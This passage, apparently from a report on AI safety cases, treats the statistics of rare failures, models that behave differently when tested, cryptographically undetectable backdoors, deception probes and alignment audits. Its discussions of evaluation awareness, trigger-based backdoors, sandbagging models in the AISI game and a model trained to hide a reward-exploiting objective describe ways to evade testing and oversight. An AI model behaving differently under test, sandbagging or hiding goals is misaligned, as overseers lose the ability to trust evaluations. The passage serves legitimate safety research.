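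Ordinary software gives some idea of how reliability gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs bring smaller gains. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

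A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident in a repair other than running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair. In a strict count, failure-free trials from before the repair can't be added to those after it. Engineers who change ten lines of ordinary code can argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies, because they can see what the lines affect. If the repair consists of more training, it may change a large share of a model's weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours changed. If the repair is a stricter classifier outside the model, it is easier to argue that the earlier evidence still applies.

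GPT-6 Cyber's published rate of staying in scope is 99.93%, or seven failures per 10,000 cases. At that rate, an agent given 3,000 similar tasks would go out of scope about twice on average. Customers will see fewer failures if OpenAI's cases were more tempting than normal work, and more if some customers push harder than the testers did. To use the figure as evidence about attackers, a reviewer would want to know how many hours the testers spent, how many failures they found in each round, and what OpenAI changed before the final count.

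### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer can sometimes learn about rare failures without waiting for them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a model may give only safe answers in a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information when it processes billions of requests. The method relies on the variation in a language model's answers to the same query. Because of this variation, each query has an "elicitation probability", the chance that it will produce the unwanted behaviour.

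A query that elicits harmful output one time in 10,000 will almost always look harmless to a tester who tries it once. If evaluators can measure such small probabilities, they can examine the worst queries in their sample and track how the highest probability grows as they add more queries. Jones and colleagues found that it grows predictably.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the query most likely to elicit a behaviour does so with probability one in a million among 1,000 queries, one in 100,000 among 10,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 100,000 queries. If the trend continues, the worst of 100 million queries will produce the behaviour one time in ten. An evaluator who had sent each of the 100,000 queries once would very probably have seen no failure and had no warning.

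Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method can extend the results of a million-query test to a billion queries, which the zero-failure bound can't do. But the forecast assumes that the trend continues and that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Evaluators can partly check these assumptions by forecasting from a tenth of their own data and comparing the forecast with the rest.

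A planted trigger would break the trend. Every ordinary query might have an elicitation probability close to zero, no matter how many the evaluators added, and the behavior could still appear when someone typed the trigger. Evaluators usually try to rule this out by arguing that nobody tampered with the training, which is a premise about how the model was built. The forecast is therefore conditional on that premise, although it can find gradual risks in a model of any origin.

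Evaluators may also want to see what a rare failure would look like in practice. A red team's best attack may not show this, because it may be strange text that no customer would write. *PosteriorBench* (2026) instead defines the task as finding transcripts that contain the unwanted behaviour and that the model would plausibly produce. The obvious method, rejection sampling, is to generate transcripts and keep only those that contain the behaviour. If the behaviour occurs once in a million transcripts, finding each example takes about a million transcripts.

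Faster methods train a second model, the sampler, to produce such transcripts directly. The benchmark measures how many runs of the original model it takes to build a sampler and how much compute each transcript takes. It also measures how often the sampler produces the behaviour, how realistic its transcripts are, and how much of the full variety they cover. Some test behaviours are simple text patterns related to real problems, such as profanity or a sudden switch of language.

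None of the earlier training methods outperformed a simple baseline that collects examples by rejection sampling and fine-tunes the original model on them. This is disappointing for safety cases because the baseline can't start until someone has found a few real examples, so it is least useful for failures too rare for anyone to have seen. When a method does find a realistic failure, though, the finding is valid however the model was built.

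### Failures that nobody notices

The zero-failure bound applies to a deployment record only if, among other conditions, somebody notices the failures. If the developer learns of only a fraction d of failures through monitors and complaints, then n uses with no known failure support a bound of 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n. With three million conversations and a detection rate of 10%, the developer can claim a failure rate below one in 100,000, not one in a million.

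Detection rates vary greatly with the kind of failure. A customer who misses a train because of a wrong answer may well complain, but a customer who asked for dangerous instructions and received them won't, and neither will one whom the chatbot has persuaded of something false. Human review covers very little of what customers don't report. On Anthropic's busiest internal platform, automated review sends only about one transcript in every one to two million to a person.

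A developer can estimate the monitors' detection rate by planting known failures in the logs and counting how many the monitors flag. If they flag 150 of 200, the detection rate for that kind of failure is about 75%. This estimate doesn't require training records, but it is probably too high because people can plant only failures they have thought of.

Developers can also discover failures late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. Anyone who had counted the company's known incidents in mid-July would have missed this one and wrongly taken June for a clean month. Any recent part of a record could be incomplete in the same way, so a reviewer should give the latest months less weight or leave them out. It is hard to say how many months, because the developer can measure the delay only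 for failures it eventually discovered.

### Uses that are not independent

The bound also assumes that each use is an independent trial, but failures can come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change. A first failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next one more likely. For a chatbot, months might pass before anyone thinks of a successful attack, and then thousands of people might copy it from a website within a day.

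Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe clustering with two numbers: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure follows straight after another failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, failures are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is instead 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average. A system that fails once in a million trials overall would then have about a 74% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure, compared with 5% if failures were independent. To support the claim of one in a million, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

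In the extreme case, λ is 1 and the chance of a clean run is 1 − x, however long the run. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials overall would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would come close to this extreme, because it would pass every test for the same reason.

Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks independence is likely but gives some weight, say 5%, to the possibility that successes cluster. They calculate the assessor's confidence in the system using the least favourable assumptions that fit these beliefs. As clean tests accumulate, confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero. This is because a longer perfect run makes it look more likely that something is wrong with the testing. The tests may be too easy, or whatever judges the results may be missing failures.

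In some of the cases that Salako and Zhao studied, a system with a few failures deserved more confidence than one with none, because a few scattered failures are evidence that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't come in long runs. This benefit is soon lost, because each further failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

A reviewer can examine most causes of clustering without knowing how the model was built. The logs will contain the number of separate customers, how often people sent nearly identical prompts, and whether most of the use came from one large company. A million conversations from a single company's automated customer service may provide only as much evidence as a few thousand independent trials.

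### A different kind of use

A system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of a setting well enough to convert one site's figure into another's. Settings differ even more for language models. A year of records from a model answering questions in a chat window is little evidence of how reliably it would behave as an agent that can send emails, run code and spend money.

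Clymer and colleagues describe several ways in which a model might behave worse as its circumstances change:

- A model that has learned to please human judges may become dishonest on work that the judges can't assess.
- A model with more options may find some unintended way to satisfy its preferences.
- A model that runs for weeks may drift in ways that don't appear in an hour.

As a remedy, they again propose releasing in stages, here by letting agents run for an hour, then a day, then a week. Each stage also adds trials of the right kind to the record. Staged deployment helps much less with failures that happen together, because models that fail for a shared reason may give no warning at an earlier stage.

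Reviewers can use the logs and the list of tools the model can reach to check whether its use has changed, without knowing how it was trained. If its use has changed, the developer may want to argue that the model will behave the same way in the new setting, for instance because it was trained on similar tasks, but that argument requires knowing the training history.

### Carrying a record over to a new model

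The last condition is that the record belongs to the system under review, including its weights, safeguards, instructions and tools. An older model's record does not meet this condition. Developers may still be tempted to use one, because they replace models every few months and a new model has almost no record of its own on the day of its release.

Other industries allow safety arguments that compare a new system with an existing one. In the United States, a new medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French law requires that a change to a railway system leave it at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much support such an argument gives.

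In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap. There is then an 89% chance that both beliefs are right, in which case the new system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. There is an 11% chance that one of them is wrong, and then nothing rules out a system that fails every time. The expected failure rate is

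0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

or about 11%, more than a hundred times worse than the old system's figure.

Testing the new system improves this quickly, because it would soon reveal a system that fails constantly. The worst-case figure falls to about 0.5% after 10 clean tests and is close to 0.1% after 1,000. But no number of clean tests brings it below the 0.1% claimed for the old system unless the assessor also has some reason to believe that the old system was perfect.

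The same formula applies to models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, and that a reviewer is 99% sure the old model fails at most once in a million conversations. The formula's result depends heavily on how sure the reviewer is that the new model is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new model is no worse | Worst-case expected failure rate before tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
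|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1.7 in a million |
| 90% | 11% | 5.4 in a million |
| 50% | 51% | 30 in a million |

A reviewer could check whether the new model is worse than the old one by running both on the same prompts and comparing their answers. This requires no training records, and it would reveal a model that had become much worse. But 10,000 prompts are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from ten in a million. The old model's deployment record is valuable because it covers failures too rare for testing to find, so testing can't show that the new model is no worse on those failures.

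For rare failures, the reviewer has to rely on knowing what changed in the build. If the developer only altered the chatbot's tone with a few thousand reviewed examples, 99% confidence might be reasonable. If it started again with new pre-training data, new reward environments and more reinforcement learning, even 50% could be too high. METR's remark that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max involved no risk-critical changes to architecture or training incentives is a premise about what changed. A reviewer without a reliable account of the build can compare the two models' weights, but this shows only whether the models differ, not whether the differences matter.

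Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula that applies when a developer argues from the success of its earlier models. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models that is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the sixth will fall short. The formula also assumes that the developer used the same method each time. Littlewood and Strigini thought this assumption would probably fail in practice, and they knew of no way to measure how similar two software products or development processes are.

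Littlewood and Strigini are more favourable to small steps, in which engineers change one part of a trusted product and use each version long enough to build its own record. This can still fail because strengthening one part of a machine sometimes moves the strain to another. AI developers could follow the practice more closely by changing fewer things between models and documenting each change. A reviewer could then give a reason for 90% or 99% confidence, but the reason would come from the development records.

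## Models that behave differently when they are tested

Statistical conclusions from clean test runs depend on the system responding to a test as it would to real use. Suppose two chatbots give identical answers to every question a reviewer asks, but one gives dangerous advice in half of its conversations with customers. The reviewer can't tell from the test results which chatbot is dangerous. More questions of the same kind won't help, because both chatbots will answer those identically too.

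A model can pass its tests and still be dangerous without any intention to deceive. A self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow may drive badly in a snowy region. A language model that passed a benchmark of polite questions may behave badly with customers who mostly write abusively. Both examples come from Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), a single-author preprint that calculates how wrong a reviewer could be about such a model.

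### When the tests rarely include the trigger

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers unless the input contains a trigger, which here can be something as ordinary as snow. The comparison uses four quantities:

- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use contains it.
- L is the loss gap, which is how much more harm the model does on average when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.
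- m is the number of tests.

The reviewer draws the tests at random from a fixed pool and uses the results to estimate the model's average harm in real use. The chance that all m tests miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. If they do, the results are the same for both models, and the reviewer has to guess between two levels of harm that are at least δL apart. If the two models are equally likely, the guess will be closer to the wrong level about half the time, and it will then be out by at least half the distance between them. For at least one of the models, the reviewer's average error is therefore at least

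(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the reviewer runs 10,000 tests, one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, half of all real inputs contain it, and L is 1. The tests have a 90% chance of missing the trigger, and the average error is at least 0.11. Srivastava also gives a simpler bound, 5δL/24, which holds whenever m × ε is at most 1/6 and is about 0.10 in this example.

The reviewer's position is worse than the bound suggests. The true level of harm in this example is either 0 or 0.5, so someone who ran no tests could answer 0.25 and be wrong by 0.25 either way. After 10,000 tests, the best possible strategy still has a worst-case average error of about 0.24.

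By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, the reviewer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. Ten inputs from real use would include it with a probability of 99.9%. But nobody has real inputs for a new model before its release, or knows in advance which differences between the test pool and real use will matter.

This proof uses a standard method and is short enough to check by hand. Another proof in the preprint, about inspecting a model's internals, still contains a failed derivation followed by its correction, so the rest of the preprint warrants more caution.

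### When testers choose their questions

A red-teamer doesn't draw questions from a fixed pool, but chooses each one in the light of earlier answers. To cover such testers, Srivastava imagines a model whose triggers lie scattered at random over all possible inputs. However cleverly the tester chooses, each question has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger. The average error is then at least

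(εL / 4) × (1 − m × ε)

With the numbers used above, this is only about two in a million, or 50,000 times smaller than the bound for tests from a fixed pool. It is this small because scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing. The unsafe model therefore does hardly more harm than the safe one, so a reviewer who confuses the two makes only a small error.

To hide a large difference in behavior from testers who may ask anything, Srivastava has to give the deployment side information that the testers lack. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, x and y, and the trigger is present when applying the function to y gives x. Someone who holds the secret can find the matching y for any x, so every message they send can contain the trigger. If each part is 128 bits long,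 a tester without the secret who pairs the parts at random has about a one in 10^38 chance of a match.

The construction also assumes that the tester can't compute the function. Otherwise the tester could pick any y, compute x and send the pair. A reviewer who had the weights and recognised the function in them could do this, so the result covers only black-box testing.

The unsafe model in this construction depends on someone who writes some of its inputs and knows something the testers can't find out, which narrows the problem for a safety case. A date after the model's release would be a poor trigger, for example, because any tester who thinks of it can type in a date.

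### What a perfect score leaves open

Statisticians call a property identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this idea to tests of whether a model behaves as intended. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Models can adjust their behaviour to cues that are more common in tests than in real use.
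- Two models exist that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

No test limited to those situations can therefore tell the two models apart, whatever rule the evaluator uses to judge the results. The proof is short because it rests mostly on the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is always inconclusive. A good score rules out models that would behave differently under test, but the evaluator needs other evidence to narrow the possibilities further.

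The paper also shows, more usefully for test designers, that a model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it has cues that distinguish them from real use. If the cues carry an amount of information I about whether the model is being tested, the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I).

Suppose the cues are so weak that the best possible guess about whether the model is being tested is right only 60% of the time. The cues then carry about 0.02 nats of information, and the probability of an action can differ between tests and real use by at most about 20 percentage points. A model that never does something in tests could still do it in a fifth of real cases. To keep the difference below one in a million, the cues would have to carry less than about 5 × 10^−13 nats, and no test designer could show that.

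Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated robot that crosses a grid containing lava. In testing, blue guardrails always mark the safe path, but in use they are there only half the time. One version of the robot always avoids lava. Another avoids the lava when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful robot failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In the conditions of use, the careful robot failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48%.

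The paper also includes a demonstration with a real language model, the small open-weight Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it to print a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and one meaning "comply" when they described deployment. The labels were harmless stand-ins for behaviour. Training took a few hundred steps on one ordinary graphics card, and the model then printed the right label every time on prompts it had not seen.

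The model behaved differently under test only when it was given the exact instructions from its training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them in 2,880 test cases, the model chose the right label in 15.9%. In two-thirds of the cases it printed no valid label, and in nearly all the rest it printed "refuse", even when the instructions described deployment. The experiment shows that anyone can easily make a test-dependent model. But this one had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to recognize a test, and a reviewer who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

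In a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the cues by penalising a model during training whenever its internal activations revealed whether it was in a test. The experiments used models with three planted faults, including a tendency to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. The training reduced the faults without measurable loss of ability. In some cases, however, the activations still revealed the trigger, and in others the bad behaviour returned as the penalty grew. Santos-Grueiro concludes that such training makes test-dependent behaviour harder for a model but can't guarantee its removal. A reviewer with the weights could use this method without knowing the model's history, though the company would then have to release the retrained version.

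### Triggers that no tester can find

Cryptographers had already studied secret triggers of the kind that Srivastava's construction needs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a trigger in the program, then sells applicants instructions for altering a few digits, such as the last ones in the amount requested, so that the program always approves the loan. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

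The company can use a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them, to hide the trigger from testers who can only send inputs. The company adds a signature check to the program. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the program's decision if the signature is valid.

The altered program differs from the original only on inputs with a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the secret key, so no efficient tester can find such an input. The method works for any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Someone who could read the altered program still could not find such an input, but might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

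For a narrower class of models, they hid the trigger even from a reviewer who has all the weights and the training data. The model, known as random Fourier features, answers yes or no according to the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here x is the input, each g is a list of random numbers, each b is a random offset, and training adjusts only the weights w. The company picks a secret list of numbers k and chooses every g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus a half. If an applicant adds k to the input, the angle in each cosine shifts by about half a turn, so every cosine changes sign and the answer does too.

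The altered g values look random to a reviewer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient method of telling them from random numbers would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers think these problems are hard enough to base new encryption standards on them. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer, but it relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

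Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version of the backdoor with ordinary scientific software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and the model's behaviour and found no evidence of a difference from a clean model. The theorem predicts this result, but passing standard tests is much weaker evidence of undetectability than the proof, and they did not try to reproduce the argument about lattices.

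### From small networks to language models

These results cover models far simpler than a frontier model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the construction that withstands full inspection applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A frontier model has many layers, and training changes its weights.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Developers normally train a language model's first layer, so the model doesn't meet these conditions.

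The trigger also differs in that adding the secret numbers changes the input a great deal but hardly changes the output. The key-holder can therefore make the network treat a very different input as if it were the original. The altered weights are so close in distribution to honest ones that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the cosine construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key-holder's, so the key gives no real advantage.

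Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) show in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that a company can hide a backdoor in a model trained by any method, provided that it obfuscates the model before handing it over. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand its code. The company converts the trained network into a logical circuit, inserts the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network. An honest company does all of this except insert the backdoor, and no efficient reviewer can tell the two networks apart.

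For a language model, Kalavasis and colleagues assume a way of hiding a secret code in an ordinary prompt, for instance in a pattern of typing errors. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and the type of obfuscation the constructions need is still impractical. Their result also depends on the honest model being obfuscated, so a reviewer could refuse to approve a model that nobody can read.

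Draguns and colleagues made the construction closest to a working chatbot. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), they built transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with triggers that no efficient tester can set off even with access to the weights. They did not make the triggers fully undetectable, so a reviewer might see that something in the weights is unusual without being able to find out what activates it or what it does.

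### Whether checking the training would help

The bank would not be safe even if the company had to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, because in the cosine construction the company follows the program exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore want any check on training to also cover the randomness. The bank could supply the random numbers, the company could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

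Such proofs take the company considerably more work than the training itself. They also work only when the company just runs a standard training method for someone else. If the bank is also paying for the company's expertise, there is no agreed program to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. A frontier developer is in this position because it both designs and runs the training. The usual development records would also be incomplete, because they rarely show where the random numbers came from.

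More training after delivery may not remove the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change its weights, whatever the training objective. A reviewer would at least notice this extreme case, because fine-tuning would change nothing.

Other defences try to disable a trigger without finding it. One adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, which drowns out a trigger smaller than the noise. But if the company knows how much noise the bank will add, it can plan a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove every trigger from a model if the correct answers mostly follow a few simple wave-like patterns. Some classification tasks may meet that condition, but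 open-ended conversation probably doesn't.

A company could have another program reword each prompt before its chatbot receives it. This should destroy a code hidden in typing errors, though perhaps not one hidden in the prompt's meaning. This defence works on the finished system, so the company doesn't need to know how the model was built.

### How well current models recognise tests

A model can behave differently in tests without anyone planting a secret trigger in it, if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness" and have begun to measure it.

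Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. About a third showed models working as agents, mostly on code. The researchers gave the transcripts to twelve models and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about whether a transcript came from a test. A transcript's score was the share of answers indicating that it came from a test.

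The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 among Anthropic's models and from 0.78 to 0.83 among OpenAI's.

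How far to trust these figures depends partly on how the questions were chosen. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20. A fixed set of questions understated the models' ability by up to 0.08.

The models also responded to the style of whoever wrote the transcript. In a separate experiment, all six models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues partly correct for this. Without a correction, a benchmark could rank models wrongly because of who produced its examples of real use.

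In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found an AUROC of up to 0.83 across nine frontier models, and up to 0.95 for agents. The rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is not a reliable measure of progress because the transcripts and questions were different.

Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised alignment evaluations, and that it reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the group's tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't reason in writing mention it less than 1% of the time, but they may recognise tests without mentioning it. A reviewer with access only to the finished Sonnet 4.5 could have measured the 80% rate but would not have known that training had raised it.

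An AUROC of 0.89 is far from the perfect recognition that the theorems allow, but a model could still use it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the signs of real use are strong enough, and the strength of those signs follows a bell curve of the same width in tests and in real use. If the model sets its threshold so high that it misbehaves in only one test in 10,000, it would misbehave in about 2.4% of real conversations, or about 0.3% with an AUROC of 0.76. In either case, a reviewer who ran 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

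Nobody has shown that a frontier model behaves like this. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, and deliberately left open whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They cite several groups that altered the activations associated with this awareness and found that the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is evidence that recognising a test can influence a model's behaviour, but not that the influence is strong enough to hide a dangerous model.

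### Whether ordinary training produces such models

Srivastava accepts that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain triggers. Santos-Grueiro likewise presents the altered Llama model only as proof that such models can exist. Someone had to design each of these systems, and training on text is very unlikely to produce a digital signature check by accident. This reply to the theorems seems right for a model that an ordinary company built in an ordinary way.

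But the reply is a claim about where the model came from. A reviewer without records of how the model was built can't use it, because someone could have planted a trigger in the model.

The reply is weaker for models that learn to recognise tests, even when the records are complete. The newest models from ordinary commercial training are the best at this. Li and colleagues report that other researchers found OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being evaluated after reinforcement learning that aimed only to make it more capable. Since ordinary training can produce this ability, a developer has to argue that the model doesn't use it to behave differently during tests, and the usual argument again depends on what the training rewarded.

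A reviewer who does not know how a model was built can still measure how well it recognises the reviewer's tests. A high score is evidence that the model has this ability, however it was trained. A low score is evidence that the tests look real to the model only if it is not deliberately answering badly to hide its awareness.

The reviewer can also make the tests more like real use, for example by replaying conversations that customers had with an earlier model. Realistic tests are much harder to build for agents, because testers have to imitate the websites, files and colleagues that an agent would work with.

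Monitoring after release helps most in the cases where the bound for passive testing is worst. If a trigger appears in half of all conversations, a company will almost certainly catch the bad behaviour in the first ten it examines, provided that someone recognises it. If the trigger is secret and its owner uses it only once, the company will probably learn of it only after the harm has happened.

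## Evidence from a model's internals and written reasoning

A model that behaves well only during tests must compute, somewhere in its network, whether a conversation is a test. A reviewer with the weights can look for that computation without knowing who built the model or how. But the search may fail. Cryptographers have shown that a builder can plant triggers in some simple models so that inspecting the weights does not reveal them.

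A reviewer can inspect a model's weights without knowing how it was built, but may need that history to draw a conclusion. If the reviewer finds a pattern of activations that switches off a chatbot's refusals, the fault is real regardless of who trained the model. A reviewer who finds nothing has to explain why the tools would have found any fault that existed. The usual explanation is that the tools worked on other models or on artificial examples, so the reviewer has to assume that this model is similar to those.

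### What a probe measures

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The usual kind multiplies each activation in one layer by a number, adds up the results, and flags the conversation if the total is above a threshold. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from two labelled groups of conversations, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adjust the numbers, without changing the model, until the probe separates the groups.

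A probe's sensitivity, α₁, is the share of bad conversations it flags. Its specificity, α₀, is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Srivastava combines the two into a measure of quality, γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Because a probe makes mistakes, the share of conversations it flags, q, differs from the share that are really bad, p. Srivastava corrects for this with

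p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / γ

Suppose a probe has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 85%, so γ is 0.8, and it flags 9% of a chatbot's conversations. About 5% of all conversations are false alarms, so the formula gives p = (0.09 − 0.05) / 0.8, or 5%.

Srivastava also calculates how many samples a reviewer needs to estimate the model's average harm in real use, on a scale from 0 to 1. To be within t of the right answer, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, the reviewer needs

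18 / (γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

samples from real use, and the same number from testing. If γ is 0.8 and t and η are both 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each. A probe with half the quality needs four times as many. The number doesn't depend on how rarely the tests include a trigger, which is the advantage over black-box testing, but it does require samples from real use, and nobody has those for a new model before release.

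The preprint's proof has a mistake that more samples would not fix. Suppose the model in the example does full harm in the bad 5% of conversations and none in the others. The average harm in a bad conversation is then 1, but Srivastava's formula gives about 0.56. The figure of 61,700 is therefore not a guarantee.

The formula for p is sound, and estimating p alone takes fewer samples. By a standard inequality, about 1,150 conversations are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence, but getting within 0.1 percentage points takes about 2.9 million. A probe is therefore an inefficient way to measure rare behaviour, since about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, provided that someone would notice a failure.

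### Measuring a probe's accuracy without real examples

These calculations assume that the reviewer knows the probe's accuracy, and a small error in that figure changes the estimate of p a great deal. If the probe's specificity is really 91%, all the flagged 9% could be false alarms, and p is 0. If it is 99%, p is about 9.5%.

A reviewer can estimate specificity from ordinary conversations, as long as the model rarely behaves badly in them. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because it requires examples of this model behaving badly in the way the reviewer is worried about, and a reviewer who had those would already know that the model was unsafe.

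Researchers therefore use stand-ins such as instructed dishonesty. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and trained a probe to tell the two instructions apart. They checked the probe by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether the probe's score rose as the test results fell. Taylor and colleagues call probes arguably the most successful method in the first phase of the game, when the blue team could not train the models.

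| Model | What the probe did | What the team made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, which sandbagged broadly | Its deception scores were high on many tests | The team didn't trust the probe and judged Cedar safe to deploy |
| Oak, which sandbagged on hacking tasks | Its scores did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform | The team rightly ignored the probe |
| Baobab, an honest model | It gave false alarms on double negatives, a habit the red team had planted for this purpose | The team saw the cause but couldn't correct for it |
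| Maple, an honest model | Its scores were high compared with a small set of ordinary chats | The team became more suspicious; a larger and more varied set of chats would have removed the effect |

The Oak result shows that a reviewer can catch a broken probe without training records. But passing the same check is evidence only if a model that underperforms on instruction has similar activations to one that underperforms from a habit learned in training. That assumption failed in a different way for Cedar at tic-tac-toe, where the probe tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

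The blue team also had to guess which layers to examine. They relied mostly on probes of the last layer, because they feared that the red team had retrained only the last few layers. A training record would have shown which layers the red team had retrained.

The rules barred the red team from training models to defeat white-box detectors, although Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training is possible. In a real safety case, this rule becomes a process premise that nobody used a similar probe to train the model. A developer who penalises a model whenever a deception probe fires may get an honest model, or one whose dishonesty no longer sets off the probe. A reviewer can partly avoid the premise by designing a new probe after receiving the weights, just as they can write new test questions, but the new probe may still resemble one used in training.

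### Audits of models with planted objectives

Reviewers use probes to look for something they have already thought of. An alignment audit is a more open search for anything that may be wrong with a model. Researchers test auditors by planting a fault in a model for them to find.

In a 2025 experiment that Anthropic describes as its own, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

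A team that has found the answer can't repeat the game, so Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

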